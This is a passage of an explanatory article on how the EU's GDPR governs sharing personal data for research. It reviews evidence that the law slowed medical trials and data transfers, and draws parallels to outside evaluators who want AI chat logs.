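# Will privacy law block the data that AI safety evaluations need? What the GDPR's effect on research suggests

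## What does the GDPR ask of anyone who shares personal data?

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on the use of information about people. The European Parliament and Council of the EU adopted it in 2016, and it has applied directly in every member state since 25 May 2018. Hospitals, shops, universities and software companies must all follow it. Under Article 3, a company with no office in the EU must also comply when it offers goods or services to people there or monitors what they do there.

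Suppose a European hospital wants to send patient records to a disease research laboratory in the United States, and an AI company wants to give some of its users' chats to an outside evaluator that tests whether its chatbot harms people. The GDPR governs both. After 2018, medical researchers complained that the GDPR had stalled transfers like the hospital's, and economists measured declines in clinical trials and research spending. Judging whether AI safety evaluators will face the same trouble requires knowing the rules, because the GDPR sets separate conditions, and a plan to share data can fail on any one of them.

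### When information counts as personal

Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. A name can identify someone, and so can an online identifier or a combination of facts about their body, finances or social life. The article defines "processing" just as broadly, to include collecting, storing, consulting, disclosing and deleting data. Giving a file to someone else is therefore processing, and needs its own justification.

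The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. Under Recital 26, part of the explanatory text before the articles, data are anonymous if neither the holder nor anyone else could identify someone from them by means "reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, the time and the technology available.

Pseudonymised data, in which someone has replaced names and other direct identifiers with codes and kept the key separately, are harder to classify. Medical researchers have worked this way for decades and often called the result anonymous. American law largely supports that description. Peloquin, DiMaio and colleagues (2020) explain in *Disruptive and avoidable* that a US hospital can keep the key and still treat records as de-identified, once it has removed eighteen listed identifiers or an expert has found the risk of identification by the recipient very small. Recital 26 of the GDPR instead treats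 coded data as personal if someone could use additional information to trace them to a person. Peloquin and colleagues, who are sharply critical of the GDPR, reported that the prevailing interpretation among European authorities treated all coded data as personal, whoever held them.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has since softened that reading in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The case concerned the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks. After the resolution of Banco Popular Español in 2017, the board asked former shareholders and creditors for comments and passed some of these to a third party in pseudonymised form. According to a summary by the law firm Clifford Chance, *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025), the court held that pseudonymised data can, in some circumstances, stop being personal for a recipient who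 has no realistic way to identify anyone. A case note in the *Global Privacy Law Review*, *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB*, calls this the "relative" approach, under which the same file may be personal data for one holder but not for another.

That helps recipients more than senders. The court also held that the comments related to their authors because they expressed personal opinions, and that the board's duty to tell people who would receive their data depended on whether the board itself could identify them when it collected the data. Chat logs, the stored records of what users and an AI system wrote to each other, are full of users' opinions. A company that can link the logs to accounts will have difficulty arguing that they are not personal data in its own hands. The definition of personal data is unlikely to narrow soon, because the member states want to keep it in the reform now under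 negotiation, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026).

### Who answers for the data, and on what ground

The GDPR assigns those who handle personal data one of two roles. A controller decides why and how to use the data and is legally responsible for that use. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. A laboratory that runs blood tests ordered by a hospital is a processor, while a laboratory that sets its own research questions is normally a controller. The difference matters for sharing because a controller that receives data needs its own legal justification for using it. Under Article 82, an injured person can also recover full compensation from any one of several parties that took part in the same processing and share responsibility for the harm.

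Every use of personal data needs at least one of the six legal bases in Article 6:

- the person has consented;
- a contract with the person makes the use necessary;
- the controller has a legal obligation to use the data in this way;
- someone's vital interests are at stake;
- the use is necessary for a task in the public interest or for the exercise of official authority;
- the use is necessary for a legitimate interest, and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh that interest.

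Several of these legal bases are narrow. Consent must be free, specific and informed, and the person can withdraw it at any time. Only EU or member-state law can create the legal obligation or public task, so a task that the US Congress gave an American agency would not count. Public authorities cannot use legitimate interest for their official tasks. Legitimate interest is often the only realistic basis for a private company that wants to share data without asking each person. The company must then weigh competing interests, and a regulator may later dispute its judgement.

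Some data need a second justification in addition to a legal basis under Article 6. Article 9 prohibits the use of special-category data, which includes data on health, sex life, ethnicity, political opinions, religion and similar matters, unless one of ten exceptions applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, data that people have manifestly made public themselves, and research under a law that provides for it. Legitimate interest is not an exception, so a company may have a legal basis under Article 6 and still have no right to use the health details in the same file. The prohibition also covers data from which a reader could infer something sensitive, according to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of European data protection authorities, in its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026).

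Even when a controller has a good legal basis, three principles in Article 5 limit what it may do. Purpose limitation requires it to collect data for stated purposes and not reuse them in incompatible ways. Data minimisation requires it to use no more data than the purpose needs. Storage limitation requires it to keep data in identifiable form no longer than necessary. The controller must be able to prove that it complies, so a careful organisation writes down its reasoning before it shares anything.

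### Sending data abroad, and the price of a mistake

A third-country transfer occurs when someone sends personal data outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) or gives someone outside it remote access to the data. Such a transfer needs both a legal basis and a permission under Chapter V of the GDPR, which sets out the options in order of preference.

The simplest way to transfer personal data outside the EU is under an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission declares that a country, or a sector within it, protects data well enough. Data can then be sent there without special authorisation. Without such a decision, the sender must provide safeguards, usually standard contractual clauses. These are a model contract, adopted by the Commission, in which the recipient accepts European-style duties. The safeguards are valid only if the people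 concerned have enforceable rights and effective legal remedies, which can depend as much on the receiving country's law as on the recipient's willingness to comply.

If neither route is open, Article 49 offers derogations for specific situations, such as when a person who knows the risks gives explicit consent, or when the transfer is necessary for important reasons of public interest recognised in EU or member-state law. As a last resort, it allows a transfer that is not repetitive, concerns only a limited number of people and serves a compelling legitimate interest. The sender must then inform both the supervisory authority and the people concerned. A continuing research partnership that transfers new records every month does not qualify for this last resort, because its transfers are repetitive.

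Violating the GDPR's basic principles, people's rights or the transfer rules can bring a fine of up to €20 million or, for an undertaking, 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €400 million. Lesser violations carry half those maximums. Authorities can also ban a use of data or suspend transfers abroad, and individuals can sue for compensation. Under Article 83(7), each country decides whether to fine its own public bodies, so a state hospital and a private company may face quite different risks for the same mistake.

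### What the GDPR relaxes for research

The legislators foresaw that rules of this kind could obstruct science. Recital 159 asks for a broad reading of "scientific research", one that takes in technological development and privately funded work. A controller that qualifies gets some relief in return for safeguards. The relief comes in pieces, scattered across the text:

| Provision | Ordinary rule | Rule for research |
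|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(b) | No reuse incompatible with the original purpose | Research counts as a compatible purpose |
| Article 5(1)(e) | Keep identifiable data only as long as needed | Longer storage, if solely for research or similar purposes |
| Article 9(2)(j) | No use of special-category data | Use permitted where necessary, if EU or national law provides for it |
| Article 14(5)(b) | Inform people when their data come from another source | No individual notice where it would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the research |
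| Article 17(3)(d) | Erase data on request, in listed cases | Refusal possible where erasure would seriously impair the research |
| Article 21(6) | People may object to certain uses | People may object, unless a public-interest task makes the research necessary |
| Article 89 | Full rights of access, correction, restriction and objection | EU or national law may limit these rights; safeguards such as pseudonymisation apply |

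Article 89 also requires researchers to use data that no longer identify anyone if they can do the work with such data.

The rule in the first row permits less than it seems to. Recital 50 suggests that a compatible reuse needs no new legal basis, which would let a hospital that lawfully collected records for treatment use them for research too. The EDPB reads the text more strictly and treats compatibility and legal basis as separate questions. In its view, the original legal basis will often cover the research, but the controller has to check, and consent or a legal obligation frequently will not cover it. Special-category data also need a new assessment under Article 9. When one controller passes data to another for research, neither has to test whether the purposes are compatible, but each still needs its own legal basis.

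Much of the rest depends on national law. Article 9(2)(j) permits research on health data only where EU or national law provides for it, and Article 9(4) lets each country add further conditions for genetic, biometric and health data. The EDPB lists Denmark, Finland, France, Germany and Italy among the countries with laws intended to supply the research exception. In 2020 Peloquin and colleagues found that the laws of several member states did not clearly permit the reuse of existing data for research. *Patients’ knowledge, preferences, and perspectives about data protection and data control* (Lalova-Spinks, Saesen and colleagues, 2024) still described national implementation as fragmented, which makes research across borders difficult. The meaning of "scientific research" also remains open. Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that a definition is part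 of the coming reform talks.

None of the provisions in the table relaxes the rules on transfers.

### One patient record, from hospital to foreign university

A public hospital in an EU country treats a woman for diabetes and keeps a record of her care. Years later, an American university asks for her record and thousands of others to study the complications of diabetes.

The hospital first replaces her name and address with a code. It keeps the key so it can check doubtful entries or pass on a finding that matters for her treatment. In the United States the record might now count as de-identified, but under the GDPR it is still personal data for the hospital. After the 2025 judgment, the university may be able to argue that the record is not personal data when the university holds it, but the hospital cannot use that argument about its own duties.

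The purpose requirement is easy to meet, because the hospital collected the data to treat the patient and research counts as compatible with that. The hospital then needs a legal basis. As a public body carrying out its tasks, it cannot rely on legitimate interest, so it looks for a national law that gives it a research task or asks for her consent. Because the record concerns health, the hospital also needs an exception under Article 9, either explicit consent or a law that permits such research. If the study draws on hospitals in four countries, the lawyers may have to repeat this analysis for each country, with its own extra conditions.

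The GDPR also requires controllers to tell people how their data will be used. The research exemption from individual notice is in Article 14, which covers only data that a controller obtained from somewhere other than the person concerned. The university can use this exemption, but the hospital can't, because it obtained its data from the patient herself and so falls under Article 13, which has no research exemption. The hospital must tell her about the new purpose before it shares the record, unless she already knows or a national law restricts the duty. An AI company that collects chats directly from its users has the same duty.

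Before sending the file, the hospital removes whatever the study does not need, perhaps her exact date of birth. It also needs a legal mechanism for the transfer. The EU–US arrangement in force when Peloquin and colleagues wrote, the Privacy Shield, was open only to for-profit businesses, so a non-profit university could not use it. The obvious alternative was standard contractual clauses, which work only if the university is able and willing to sign them. If the GDPR does not apply to the university directly, the contract binds it instead.

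The duties continue after the university receives the record. The transfer rules also apply if the university forwards the data to a partner in a third country. If the hospital erases the patient's record at her request, it must tell the university, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A controller may refuse to erase data if doing so would seriously impair the study.

No single rule forbids the study, but the hospital must meet the requirements at every stage before it can share the record. One missing law or unsigned contract is enough to prevent sharing. The hospital also has little to gain by taking a risk, because it bears the legal responsibility while others get most of the scientific benefit.

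### What a prediction would need

An argument from medical research to AI evaluation must start with evidence that the GDPR affected medical research. Complaints from researchers show frustration but don't establish that effect, and a fall in research after May 2018 may have had other causes. A convincing estimate has to compare organisations that the GDPR affected heavily with similar ones that it affected less.

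One also needs to know how the law prevented the data from being shared. The patient's record could have stayed in the hospital because no national law permitted its use, because the university could not accept the contract, or because a lawyer considered the maximum fine and advised against the whole project. These problems call for different remedies, and they can't be distinguished by counting clinical trials.

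Finally, whatever hindered research must also apply to AI safety evaluations. Article 9(4) lets countries add their own conditions, but only for genetic, biometric and health data. If differences between national health laws were the main obstacle, chats about homework and tax returns would be largely unaffected, though chats about depression might be affected. If the obstacle was fear of fines, a large AI company has at least as much reason to hesitate as the hospital had, and possibly more, since its maximum fine depends on its turnover and no country can exempt it as a public body.

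## Did medical research shrink after the GDPR, and by how much?

Clinical trials in Europe's largest countries increased when the GDPR took effect. *How Data Localization Restrictions Hurt Health Care*, a critical analysis by Brannon and Cotti for the libertarian Cato Institute, reported that new trials in France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom rose by 17.5% between 2015–2017 and 2018–2019. Economists who blame the GDPR for a decline usually mean that research grew less than it would have without the law. The two most detailed estimates are about 18% fewer mid-stage drug trials at the companies that relied most on Europe, and about 39% lower research spending at drug and biotechnology companies based in places with strict privacy laws. Both depend on an assumption about what would otherwise have happened.

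Europe's share of the world's clinical trials is a poor measure of whether its research shrank after the GDPR. Koski (2025), in *Privacy Regulation and R&D Investments*, a working paper from the Finnish institute ETLA, cites a fall in Europe's share of commercial trials from 22% in 2013 to 12% in 2023, but also an industry count in which the share fell only from 25% to 19%. The GDPR applied only in the second half of that decade, and two endpoints cannot show when the decline happened. Europe's share can also fall while its research grows, if other regions grow faster. By Koski's figures, drug companies' research spending rose by 68% in Europe between 2010 and 2022, from €27.9 billion to €47.0 billion, but by 85% in the United States and by more than 750% in China.

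### Estimating what would have happened

Almost all the economic studies of the GDPR use a method called difference-in-differences, according to Martin and von Grafenstein (2026), in *Innovation and the GDPR*, a critical review of that literature by an innovation researcher and a legal scholar. The method compares how much the more and the less affected groups changed once the law applied. The figures in this example are invented:

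| Invented example | Trials a year before the law | Trials a year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that used European hospitals | 50 | 48 | −2 |
| Companies that used hospitals elsewhere | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −12 |

The first group ran 48 trials a year, two fewer than before. If it would have grown like the second group without the law, it would have run 60. The law's estimated effect is therefore 12 fewer trials a year, or 20%.

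This comparison is valid only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the law. Researchers can check whether the trends were parallel before the law, but not whether they would have stayed parallel without it.

The method also exaggerates the loss when research moves from one group to the other. Suppose each group would have run 54 trials without the law, and the law moved six trials from the first group to the second. The groups would then run the same 48 and 60 trials, and the method would again show 12 missing trials, although the total was still 108. Such an estimate can therefore show that a law put some companies at a disadvantage without showing that the world lost any research.

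### Trials and research budgets

Kao and Kang (2026), in *Data Privacy and Medical Innovation*, applied the method to drug companies, comparing those that had relied heavily on EU trial sites before the GDPR with those that had relied on them less. The companies that had relied most on EU sites ran about 18% fewer Phase II trials, according to UCLA Anderson Review's summary, *Unintentionally, EU Data Protections Impede Development of New Medicines*. In Phase II, the middle stage of drug testing, researchers look for signs that a drug works, usually in no more than a few hundred patients. These companies also enrolled fewer patients, used fewer sites and studied fewer diseases. Their trials took longer and more often ended early.

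Kao and Kang's study is the best evidence that the GDPR held back medical research. They measured each company's exposure before the law applied, so a company could not change groups by reacting to it. Shocks that hit all drug companies equally also cancel out. But anything else that made Europe a worse place to run trials after 2018 could distort the result, because it would have hurt the same companies most. Some of the missing trials may also have gone to less exposed competitors, as in the second version of the invented example.

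The GDPR's effect on partnerships is more relevant to AI evaluation than its effect on the number of trials. Kao and Kang found that joint trials declined overall because companies formed fewer new partnerships, while work with existing partners increased modestly. This is what one would expect if the GDPR made data-sharing arrangements harder to set up than to continue. An outside evaluator that has never worked with a given AI company is in the position of a new partner. Younger companies accounted for most of the lost partnerships. The evidence on company size is less clear. Kao and Kang's abstract reports little variation by size, whereas UCLA Anderson Review describes a slight drop at large companies and a significant one at small ones.

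Koski looked at money instead of trials. She took the European Commission's annual lists of the companies that spend most on research, from 2013 to 2023, and selected 390 pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies. Her first group had headquarters in the EU, the wider European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Japan or South Korea, all of which adopted the GDPR or a similar law in that period. The comparison group had headquarters in countries that did not, and about 90% of it was American. After matching companies by staff numbers, sales and profits in 2015, she estimated the gap in research spending for each year after the law took effect. The ranges below follow from the standard errors she reports:

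| Years after the law took effect | Calendar year for EU companies | Estimated difference in research spending | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2018 | +8% | −11% to +30% |
| 1 | 2019 | −10% | −27% to +10% |
| 2 | 2020 | +2% | −25% to +40% |
| 3 | 2021 | −24% | −41% to −3% |
| 4 | 2022 | −39% | −53% to −20% |

The data for the first three years are consistent with no effect. The well-known 39% figure comes from the last row and covers only European companies. South Korea reformed its law in 2020 and Japan in 2022, so companies in those countries had not reached their fourth year when the data ended.

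Koski's further checks support the view that privacy law contributed to the gap. The two groups did not differ reliably before the laws took effect. No gap appeared among makers of food, drinks, cars and general industrial goods, which need little personal data for their research. The fourth-year shortfall was larger for companies without foreign affiliates (63%) than for multinationals (27%), and larger for small and medium-sized companies (50%) than for large ones (28%). But these comparisons are rough. Given the standard error, the shortfall for companies without foreign affiliates could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 82%.

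The 39% is European companies' average shortfall relative to a mostly American comparison group. The average counts a small biotechnology company as much as a giant, so Europe's total research spending could rise even while the average company fell behind. The comparison also sorts companies by headquarters, so an American company that runs trials in Spain counts as unaffected even though it must follow the GDPR there. This would tend to hide part of the law's effect.

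The Commission's selection of companies may push the estimate in the other direction. Its lists cover the 2,500 biggest research spenders in the world and also the 1,000 biggest in the EU. An American company that cuts its budget can therefore drop out of the data while a European company of the same size stays in, which would make American companies look healthier than they are. The food and car makers came from the same lists and showed no gap, so this is unlikely to explain the whole result.

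### Lost or moved?

The missing European trials may matter less to patients if they took place elsewhere. In *Implementation of data protection laws in the European Union and in California*, Yom-Tov and Ofran (2022) used two registries to check whether trials had moved. ClinicalTrials.gov, run by the US government, had 249,387 trials between January 2011 and July 2021, and a World Health Organization platform had 578,910. Yom-Tov and Ofran projected the pre-May 2018 trend forward and compared it with the number of trials registered afterwards.

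In countries without comprehensive privacy laws, Phase I and Phase II trials rose well above the earlier trend. In GDPR countries, the American registry showed no significant change, but the WHO data showed a drop in Phase II trials. The WHO data also showed a drop in the large Phase III trials everywhere, which the GDPR can hardly explain. Company-funded trials increased by 18% in countries without comprehensive privacy laws and did not change in countries with them. Pakistan, Turkey, Mexico, Hong Kong and Egypt had the largest increases among countries with at least 250 trials.

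Yom-Tov and Ofran also counted trials that took place in both kinds of country, which are the most likely to send data across a legal border. The number of these trials grew by 2%, compared with 13% for trials that stayed within one kind of country.

If the GDPR had driven scientists out of Europe, the number of papers from Europe should eventually have declined. Yom-Tov and Ofran searched 47,299 papers that mentioned a trial phase and found no change in trend after May 2018. They suggest that researchers stayed at their home institutions and ran trials abroad. But they acknowledge that papers can appear years after a trial begins, so three years may have been too short to see a decline.

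Martin and von Grafenstein consider Yom-Tov and Ofran's study seriously flawed. It grouped EU members with countries that only had an adequacy decision, such as Israel and Japan, although those countries did not adopt the GDPR in May 2018. Trial numbers fell in the adequacy countries from early 2018 but only levelled off in the EU, and it would be strange for the GDPR to have a weaker effect where it applied. The study's single trend line for 2011–2018 also hides large fluctuations, and it counted the United States as a country with data protection because of a Californian law that took effect only in 2020.

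Martin and von Grafenstein's complaint that the study does not account for COVID-19 is only partly fair. Yom-Tov and Ofran plotted the numbers with and without COVID-19 trials, but removing those trials does not correct for the other trials that hospitals postponed during the pandemic. Their results are consistent with early trials moving out of Europe, but they say they cannot prove that privacy laws caused such a move.

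Brannon and Cotti found a much sharper change in trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American public funder of medical research. NIH-funded trials in France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom fell by 47.5%, although the total number of trials in those countries increased. NIH-funded trials inside the United States rose by 20.7%. Because the fall was limited to projects with one foreign funder, a general decline of European medicine cannot explain it. One possible cause is an obstacle to sending data to American public bodies, since the NIH had particular difficulty with the contracts that the GDPR requires.

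Still, this is a simple before-and-after comparison, so a change in the NIH's own priorities could have produced the same fall. Brannon and Cotti give percentages without the numbers of trials, so the fall may reflect only a small number of trials. They also count all of 2018 as "after", although the GDPR applied only from late May.

### The pandemic, Brexit and a new trials law

Three other events disrupted European trials in the same years. COVID-19 filled hospitals from early 2020. The United Kingdom left the EU in January 2020 and the single market at the end of that year. In January 2022 the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation began to replace the old procedure for authorising drug trials, so companies had to learn a new one.

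Timing helps distinguish these causes. UCLA Anderson Review quotes Kao and Kang as calling the fall in trials "immediate and persistent". A fall that began in 2018 cannot have started with the pandemic or the Clinical Trials Regulation, though both may have prolonged it. Brexit is harder to rule out, because companies knew after the 2016 referendum that the rules for British sites might change. If Brexit were the main cause, companies that had used British hospitals should have cut back more than those that had used French or German ones.

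Koski's estimates are much more vulnerable to these alternative explanations, because the gap in spending became clear only in 2021 and 2022, after the pandemic had changed drug research everywhere. Her method removes any effect that was equal across countries, but not a pandemic boom that raised American research budgets more than European ones. The Clinical Trials Regulation came too late to explain the gap in 2021 but could have contributed to the one in 2022. Koski herself points to the Court of Justice's July 2020 ruling, which ended the Privacy Shield for data transfers to the United States. If she is right, part of the 39% comes from a dispute about American surveillance rather than from the GDPR's general rules on research.

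The two studies also differ on when the decline began. The number of trials fell at once, but there was no reliable fall in spending for three years. This may be because a trial already under way costs money for years, so a company that started fewer trials in 2018 might not have spent much less until 2021. Or the fall in spending may have had a separate cause. The 18% estimate is therefore safer evidence about the GDPR, though it covers only one phase of drug testing.

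### Evidence from other industries

If the GDPR made personal data harder to use, it should have hurt businesses outside medical research too. Johnson (2024) reviewed the literature in *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation* and concluded that the law raised companies' costs, reduced their revenue and made investors less willing to fund technology firms. Much of this research concerns websites. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), another review, cites a study by Goldberg and colleagues that found a 12% fall in page views and online sales revenue.

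*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), by Demirer and colleagues, is the study that most directly measures the use of data. They compared the European and American customers of one cloud-computing provider. By 2020, the European companies stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing power than the American ones, relative to earlier trends. Because storage fell more than computing, they inferred that the GDPR had made data about 20% more expensive. UCLA Anderson Review repeats that figure in its account of the drug trials.

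Martin and von Grafenstein reject the idea that the GDPR caused this gap. The GDPR regulates computation on personal data as well as storage, so they see no reason why it should make storage in particular more expensive. The gap was also largest among manufacturers, at 40% for storage, and much smaller among software and service companies, which they expect to handle more personal data. They suggest that cloud use may have grown faster in the United States because of AI investment, which more than doubled there between 2018 and 2020. European companies' demand for cloud services grew too, quadrupling between 2018 and 2022.

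Martin and von Grafenstein's objection matters for any prediction about AI evaluation. A 20% increase in the price of data would lead organisations to share somewhat less of it. They think the evidence points instead to uncertainty about the law and to uses that organisations believe it forbids. In that case, a company might share nothing, even if sharing would cost very little.

Investment shows a similar pattern of slower growth. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (2025), by Jia, Jin and colleagues, examined venture capital, the money that investors put into young companies, from 2014 to 2019. It compared Europe with the United States, the period before the GDPR with the period after, and industries that depend heavily on data with those that do not. In the data-dependent European industries, financing rounds that included American investors but no EU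 ones fell by 19.2% relative to the others.

According to Martin and von Grafenstein, total venture investment in the EU nevertheless kept growing until 2021. Jia and colleagues' data end in 2019, too early to show whether American investors later returned. Some early effects of the GDPR faded. In one study that Martin and von Grafenstein cite, European news and media websites had an average of about 87 third-party cookies (small files that let outside companies track a visitor). The average fell to 32 when the law took effect, then rose to 58.

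Other results have not held up to criticism. A widely cited study found that around 2018 a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and the number of new apps fell by half, and it attributed both changes to the GDPR. Critics later pointed out that Google was removing low-quality apps at the time, and that Apple's store had no comparable loss of apps.

Martin and von Grafenstein expected their review to find modest effects, but concluded that the GDPR has, on balance, significantly harmed innovation in Europe. However, the effects that studies have measured are mostly small. In German survey data up to 2020, the GDPR did not reduce companies' overall output of new products and processes, but sales of entirely new products fell by 0.9% while sales from smaller improvements rose by 1.8%.

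They found little systematic quantitative evidence on medicine and relied mainly on case reports and on American studies that found state privacy laws slowed the adoption of data-based medical technology. Their discussion of medical innovation does not cover Kao and Kang or Koski, whose results would strengthen it.

### Where the figure of 5,000 projects comes from

The most dramatic number in this debate is a count of research projects. *International Sharing of Personal Health Data for Research*, published in April 2021 by three networks of European academies (ALLEA, EASAC and FEAM), states in its summary that in 2019 the GDPR's obstacles to data transfers "affected" more than 5,000 joint projects between the NIH and countries of the European Economic Area. The trade publication pharmaphorum's *GDPR represents an “urgent threat” to the EU’s research leadership role* repeated that more than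 5,000 projects had been affected "in 2019 alone", which sounds like the damage from a single year. Koski also mentions thousands of affected projects.

The main text of the academies' report, however, describes approximately 5,000 projects that were under way between the NIH and European partners, most of which had started before the GDPR. It says the proportion that involved data sharing "is not known but it is probably high". The figure therefore counts existing collaborations that the GDPR might affect. It does not show how many of them stopped, were delayed or even tried to send personal data.

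Both passages cite the same slides, from a talk that Robert Eiss, an NIH official, gave in Brussels on 19 November 2019. Alzheimer Europe's *Representatives from the NIH, academia, industry and the European Commission attend meeting* (2019) reports that Eiss spoke of substantial delays in transfers from the NIH's European partners, but it mentions no mass cancellation. Eiss gave the example of an Alzheimer's project that had to analyse American and European DNA data separately.

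A smaller number is better evidence of actual disruption. In *Confusion over Europe's data-protection law is stalling scientific progress* (*Nature*, 2020), Eiss reported that the GDPR had stalled at least 40 clinical and observational studies of cancer risk. He also described a 25-year-old diabetes study that lost 18 months before senior officials intervened. Eiss was the NIH's contact for researchers with such problems, so he was well placed to hear of them but probably heard mostly from those in difficulty.

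Dividing 40 by 5,000 does not give the share of projects that the GDPR stalled, because the 40 studies all concerned cancer, Eiss gave the number as a minimum, and nobody knows how many of the 5,000 needed to move data. According to the academies' report, much of the European contribution to the US National Cancer Institute's Cohort Consortium had also come to a standstill. A count of projects would understate this larger disruption, because the consortium combines more than 60 long-running studies, most with tens of thousands of participants.

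### Counting the data itself

Most of these studies measure trials or spending, not whether anyone shared data. A drug company planning a new trial has no patient data yet and can recruit its patients in another country. For this reason, Yom-Tov and Ofran expected such trials to move more easily than research on existing records. An evaluator who wants to know how a chatbot has treated its European users needs existing records and cannot recruit users elsewhere instead. A count of new trials may therefore miss research on existing records, which is the kind most similar to AI evaluation.

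A direct measure would count the datasets researchers requested, the requests institutions refused and the files they delivered, before and after May 2018. None of the studies above does this. Martin and von Grafenstein see strong anecdotal evidence that the GDPR and national laws made medical data less available, but write that the size of the effect "remain[s] to be quantified".

Three pieces of evidence come closer to answering this question than the trial counts do. First, Eiss wrote in *Navigating international data transfers under GDPR* (2021) that the NIH had reached only one data use agreement under the GDPR in more than three years. The piece was published by GA4GH, an alliance that promotes the sharing of genomic data. The agreement allowed the diabetes study, a partnership with Finland's national health institute, to resume. Eiss did not say how many agreements the NIH had sought,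 so we can't calculate a refusal rate from this.

Martin and von Grafenstein describe the other two. Researchers at a major German university hospital wanted to share clinical datasets, and politicians pressed them to, but the hospital shared very little because compliance was so complicated. The researchers who reported this blamed the way German institutions apply the GDPR, and noted that Dutch and Austrian practice seemed more favourable. Their account covers only one hospital and has no figures from before 2018 for comparison.

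The other study examined research with Finland's medical registries before and after two laws, the GDPR in 2018 and a national act on the secondary use of health data in 2020. It found that the national act had harmed registry research but that the GDPR had done no measurable damage, although a transfer to the NIH stalled for 18 months in the same country.

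## How did privacy rules slow or stop the sharing of research data?

National laws and the GDPR's transfer rules also hindered data sharing elsewhere in Europe, as they had in Finland. Researchers there also reported that they struggled to obtain patients' consent, that the law covered coded data they had thought anonymous, and that institutions refused to share data that they could lawfully have shared. A single project could meet several of these obstacles, so the evidence rarely shows how much each one hindered sharing.

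### Contracts that American public bodies could not sign

Peloquin and colleagues explain that the US government cannot agree to the European Commission's standard contractual clauses, the obvious safeguard for a European institute that wants to send records to the NIH year after year. This is because the clauses send disputes to European courts, and the parties may not alter the wording. State universities and public hospitals often cannot agree to them either, because of their own states' laws.

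For federal bodies the main difficulty is sovereign immunity, the principle that nobody can sue a government without its consent. In 2021 Bentzen, Castro and colleagues, in *Remove obstacles to sharing health data with researchers*, went through the GDPR's transfer routes and found none that worked for continuing research with such bodies:

| Transfer route | Obstacle for the NIH in 2021 |
|---|---|
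| Adequacy decision | None covered the United States |
| Standard contractual clauses | Some terms conflicted with US federal law |
| Agreement between public bodies | The EDPB's guidelines led to the same conflict |
| Code of conduct, certification or specially approved contract | No EDPB guidelines yet, and a long approval process |
| Explicit consent or public interest, under Article 49 | Only for exceptional transfers, not repeated ones |

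The obstacle was not absolute, since the NIH did reach its one agreement for the Finnish diabetes study.

In July 2020 a judgment of the Court of Justice made transfers harder for everyone else too. The case, *Schrems II*, concerned Facebook's transfers of Europeans' data to the United States. According to *International transfers of personal data for health research following Schrems II* (Hallinan, Bernier and colleagues, 2021), the court found that American law let intelligence agencies collect Europeans' data more broadly than necessary and gave Europeans no adequate remedy in court. The court therefore struck down the Privacy Shield. It left the standard clauses in force, but a sender can now rely on them only if the receiving country's protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, or if extra measures make up the difference.

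Hallinan and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to every other contract or arrangement that the GDPR accepts as a safeguard, and to countries other than the United States. Before the judgment, a university could use one standard agreement for all its foreign partners. Afterwards, it had to assess the law of each partner's country and risked a fine if it got this wrong. Replacing names with codes could count as an extra measure, but according to Bentzen and colleagues, health datasets with many variables could not meet the EDPB's description of adequate coding.

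The NIH's problem began before *Schrems II*. Eiss had spoken publicly about delays in 2019, and Peloquin and colleagues described the problem in March 2020, four months before the judgment. The judgment mainly added work for universities and companies that had been able to sign the clauses. Hallinan and colleagues infer this extra work from the law and do not measure it.

Other research was affected besides the 40 or more cancer studies that Eiss counted. Bentzen and colleagues report that Denmark's Statens Serum Institut stopped sending data to the NIH for a long-standing collaboration on diabetes. The International Agency for Research on Cancer also could not receive data from European studies. Although the agency is in Lyon, France, it belongs to the World Health Organization, and the GDPR's transfer rules apply to international organisations as well as to foreign countries.

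Named institutions stopped particular transfers for a legal reason that anyone can check in the contracts, which is good evidence that privacy rules were the cause. The evidence on how often this happened is poor, because nobody has published a list of planned transfers and the share that failed. Bentzen also worked at the Cancer Registry of Norway, which gave her first-hand knowledge and an interest in the outcome.

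The obstacle depended on who was receiving the data. A US federal agency that wanted European users' chats in 2021 would have had the same difficulty as the NIH in signing the contract, while a private American evaluator could at least have signed it.

### Asking patients for consent

Ireland added its own conditions to the GDPR in August 2018. Its Health Research Regulations forbid using identifiable data in health research unless the patient has given explicit consent or a national committee has granted an exemption. The GDPR permits such national rules but does not require them.

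Mee, Kirwan and colleagues (2020), in *What GDPR and the Health Research Regulations (HRRs) mean for Ireland*, describe a breast cancer study that could include only 399 of its 1,987 intended patients, or 20%. St James's Hospital in Dublin had diagnosed these patients between 2004 and 2014. The researchers now needed consent from each patient, or from a relative if the patient had died:

| Stage | People | Lost at this stage |
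|---|---|---|
| Intended patients | 1,987 | |
| Patients or relatives contacted | 812 | 1,175 |
| Forms returned | 615 | 197 |
| Apparently willing to take part | 509 | 106 |
| Forms complete enough to use | 399 | 110 |

The study by Mee and colleagues is weak support for their claim that the Irish regulations seriously damaged research. The team began asking for consent in October 2017, ten months before the regulations existed. It never contacted three-quarters of the missing patients. One part-time nurse had a year for the whole task, and in 149 cases the patient had died and the family doctor had no contact details for a relative. The GDPR does not apply to the dead, and an ethics committee had asked for relatives' consent because of professional guidance for doctors.

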